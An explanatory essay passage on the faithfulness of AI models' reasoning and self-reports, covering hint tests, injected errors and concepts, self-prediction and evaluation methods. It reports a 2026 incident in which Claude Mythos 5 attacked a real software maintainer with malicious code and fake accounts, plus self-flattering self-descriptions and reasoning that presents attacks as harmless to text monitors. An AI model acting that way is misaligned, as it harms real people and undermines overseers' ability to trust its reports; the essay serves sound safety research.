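DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest faithfulness rate in the first study, but in 92.5% of its cases here the words about the hint appeared only in its reasoning, so someone who read only its answers would not have learned about the hint.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an admission. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the word search found a mention in the reasoning in 97.5% of cases. A language model that judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence found this in only 53.9%, probably because reasoning can mention the professor's opinion without presenting it as the reason for the answer. Some of the search terms, such as "source" and "pattern", could also appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint. Young reports in one paper that three ways of classifying the same cases gave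 overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and in the other that the choice of method can change the rate by up to 30 points. A rate of 40% by one method and 60% by another may therefore describe equally faithful models.

### When the written reasoning affects the answer

The hint test can show that a model's stated reasoning leaves something out, but not whether the stated reasoning affected the answer. To test this, Jia and Mu took problems that a model had solved correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026). If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step can't have determined the result, and if it reached a wrong one, it had probably built on the error.

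Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, gave a wrong answer after 3.9% of the errors researchers introduced in school arithmetic problems, 22.3% of those in exam questions on academic subjects and 40.9% of those in a set of harder reasoning problems. The kinds of error differed between subjects, so the researchers also compared the effect of a single kind, changing a number. This led to a wrong answer in about 4% of cases for school arithmetic and 64.5% for long chains of arithmetic. Another small model, trained specifically to reason, was less affected by the errors and showed a weaker pattern.

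This suggests that written reasoning is more informative when a problem is hard for the model, because the model depends on it more. On easy problems, the text may have little effect on the answer. Jia and Mu argue that monitoring is difficult in both cases, because the text is uninformative on easy problems and a bad step has already affected the answer on hard ones. Their point about hard problems seems too pessimistic, because a person or program could still read the bad step before anyone acts on the answer. Their results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, and from errors the models would not have made themselves.

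Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, left the reasoning unaltered. They restarted small models from each step 50 times and measured how often the models reached the original answer. They counted a step as important if including it changed that percentage substantially. Harder problems again had more of these steps, but they were difficult to recognize from the text. In one geometry problem, two steps began almost identically, with a suggestion that there might be an error. The first made no difference, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the reasoning could only partly identify the important steps, and a person who finds one step especially convincing may do no better.

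### Injected concepts

A model might also have direct access to some of its internal states, in the way people know what they are feeling. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation can't establish this, because models learn from text in which people describe their inner lives. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, sets four criteria for introspection.

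- The model's description of its state must be accurate.
- It must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a neural network may just be repeating its training.
- The dependence must be internal. If a model notices that it keeps writing about aquariums and infers that it is preoccupied with them, it has learned nothing that a reader couldn't.
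- The model must represent the state as a state of its own before describing it. If someone stimulates the concept "love" while the model is completing the sentence "I am thinking about", it may simply produce the word.

To test these criteria, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for text in capital letters, subtracted its activations for ordinary text, and added the difference to its activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey had told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before the injection had affected anything it wrote, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own text. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey warns that other details in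 these replies, such as how the thought felt, may be confabulation.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about it, Claude called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its answer depended on its earlier internal state, whereas most of the people in Johansson and colleagues' experiment defended a choice they had never made. But altering that state also led Claude to claim an intention it had never had.

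The fourth criterion is the hardest to satisfy, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. Injected concepts were the only unusual events in Lindsey's experiment, so a model that noticed any oddity would appear to notice injections. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt describing the model as obsessed with a topic. Two models that had done well at telling injections from normal trials often labelled these trials as injections too. They still couldn't tell injections from altered prompts when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. The researchers had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested, which might have done better.

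In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that noticing an internal disturbance can itself be introspection if the report depends on that disturbance. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text and asked models where it was. Three small models were right 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They also found small groups of components that affected whether a model reported a disturbance and which place it named. But they had selected the 300 concepts that the models located best, and one model often reported an injection when there was none. A model that can locate a disturbance in its activations may also still be unable to say why it recommended one hotel over another.

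Asking about a state can also change it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes to measure states such as happy versus sad and bored versus interested, and tracked these states through conversations with eight models. At each turn they also asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9. The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading from before the question, and more strongly related to the reading just after it. The question typically shifted the reading by 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. A model's rating may therefore describe a state that the question helped to create.

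### Asking a model what it would do

For many practical purposes, a model's inner states matter less than whether it can predict its own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine kinds of test to measure how often 12 models did things like lie under pressure, misuse tools or give up a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. The table shows how well various predictions correlated with what the models did.

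| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| How other models had actually behaved | 0.53 |

The last four rows use the same test questions or measured behavior, so they can be compared with each other but not with the first row. A model's answers about itself were no better than its answers about AI in general, and slightly worse than what other models said about themselves. This closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that outsiders could guess people's reasons about as well as the people themselves. The larger models from leading companies were better at predicting how AI systems behave, but no better at predicting how they differed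 from the rest.

The one reliable effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. Models' estimates of their own rates of harmful behavior were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for a generic AI agent.

In some of the tests all the models behaved alike, so self-knowledge could add little. The null result is more informative where they differed, such as in following a company's policies during long tasks. Training can also make models' accounts of themselves more accurate. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Binder and others in which models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models with the same information. In another, Plunkett and others trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision, and the models could then report those weights fairly accurately. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained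 models on records of the models' own behavior, the training also changed that behavior, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before.

### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, as it often does to measure what a model can do. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed, and AISI (2026) says it caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5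 took actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. It might have believed this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident. They took the summary of its work that the model relied on just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With each version, they let the model continue its task in some runs, using simulated responses so that nothing reached the internet. In other runs, they instead asked it whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

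After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three runs out of 25. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they called the attack harmful. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in just three models.

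Someone who had interviewed Mythos 5 about the attack would have heard the right answer and might reasonably have trusted it. The answer was not necessarily a lie, because the answers and the attacks came from separate runs. The model may have answered a direct question accurately but failed to apply the same judgment in the middle of a long task. AISI's researchers suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't check this without knowing more about the training.

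Reading the model's reasoning during the attack would have been of limited help. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit thought about harm to real people. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and warn that a program monitoring the text for bad intentions could miss an attack that the text presents as harmless.

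The replays also have weaknesses. They all start from one incident, and the summaries gave the model mixed signals because they still contained the earlier work that had led up to the attack. A model may also have recognized the replay as a simulation in which no real person was at risk. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for this reason. They still recommend treating such behavior as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 had also described real people as simulated.

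### What evaluators can use instead of an interview

Repeated trials can reveal behavior that a single conversation would probably miss. If the true rate of attacks despite the "DO NOT ATTACK" section is 3 in 25, a single test would have had an 88% chance of showing no attack. Repeated trials also let researchers compare models. When Anthropic replayed the original run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. But even many trials can miss rare behavior. A model that misbehaves in none of 100 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 cases in a million uses.

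Trials that all use the same scenario may also reveal more about the scenario than about the model, so evaluators vary the setting. AISI's researchers followed their replays with 100 simulated hacking exercises and found that other models made similar attacks. An earlier project, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while doing coding work in a simulated AI laboratory, and confirmed no cases. A reassuring result is harder to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness of a possible test.

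Invented scenarios can also be poor substitutes for the situations that matter. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new scenarios from descriptions of their tests and measured how the 12 models behaved in them. Behavior in the new scenarios correlated at only 0.14 with behavior in the original tests, though the correlation was 0.56 for tests of whether AI agents would act against the people they worked for.

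Measuring a model's internal activity could avoid some of these problems, since it doesn't rely on what the model says or how it behaves in a test. The most convincing measurements involve changing that activity. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If they had been wrong about the feature, the replacement would probably have had some other effect or none. But this work takes a lot of human effort for each question.

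The natural language autoencoder, a method that requires fewer resources, trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can allow this without being a true account of what the activation does, much as a nickname can identify a person without describing them. For example, the first copy might describe an activation as the model's belief that it is being tested, when the activation only encodes that the prompt looks artificial. Anthropic, which developed the method, checks important findings in other ways before relying on them. Evaluators who read these fluent descriptions as a model's private thoughts would repeat Lemoine's mistake.

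### Uses of talking to a model

Talking to a model is a good way to test how it handles conversation. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot responds sensibly to a frightened patient has to have people talk to it many times, in many moods. The company is testing the replies themselves, so it doesn't matter whether they describe anything inside the model.

A conversation can also turn up things worth checking, since investigators who already suspect a problem can ask a model what it did and compare the reply with the logs. AISI explains that it discovered the July incident because its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, not because anyone questioned the model. An admission deserves more attention than a denial, since models tend to describe themselves too favorably. But an admission isn't proof, because a model may also agree with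 whatever the questioner seems to expect, as LaMDA did.

Users can run a simple version of the hint test themselves. If a chatbot says it recommends a hotel because of its low price, the user can open a new conversation, give the same details with a higher price, and see whether the recommendation changes. Repeating the test a few times would help rule out chance. If the chatbot keeps recommending the hotel at twice the price, the low price probably wasn't the reason.
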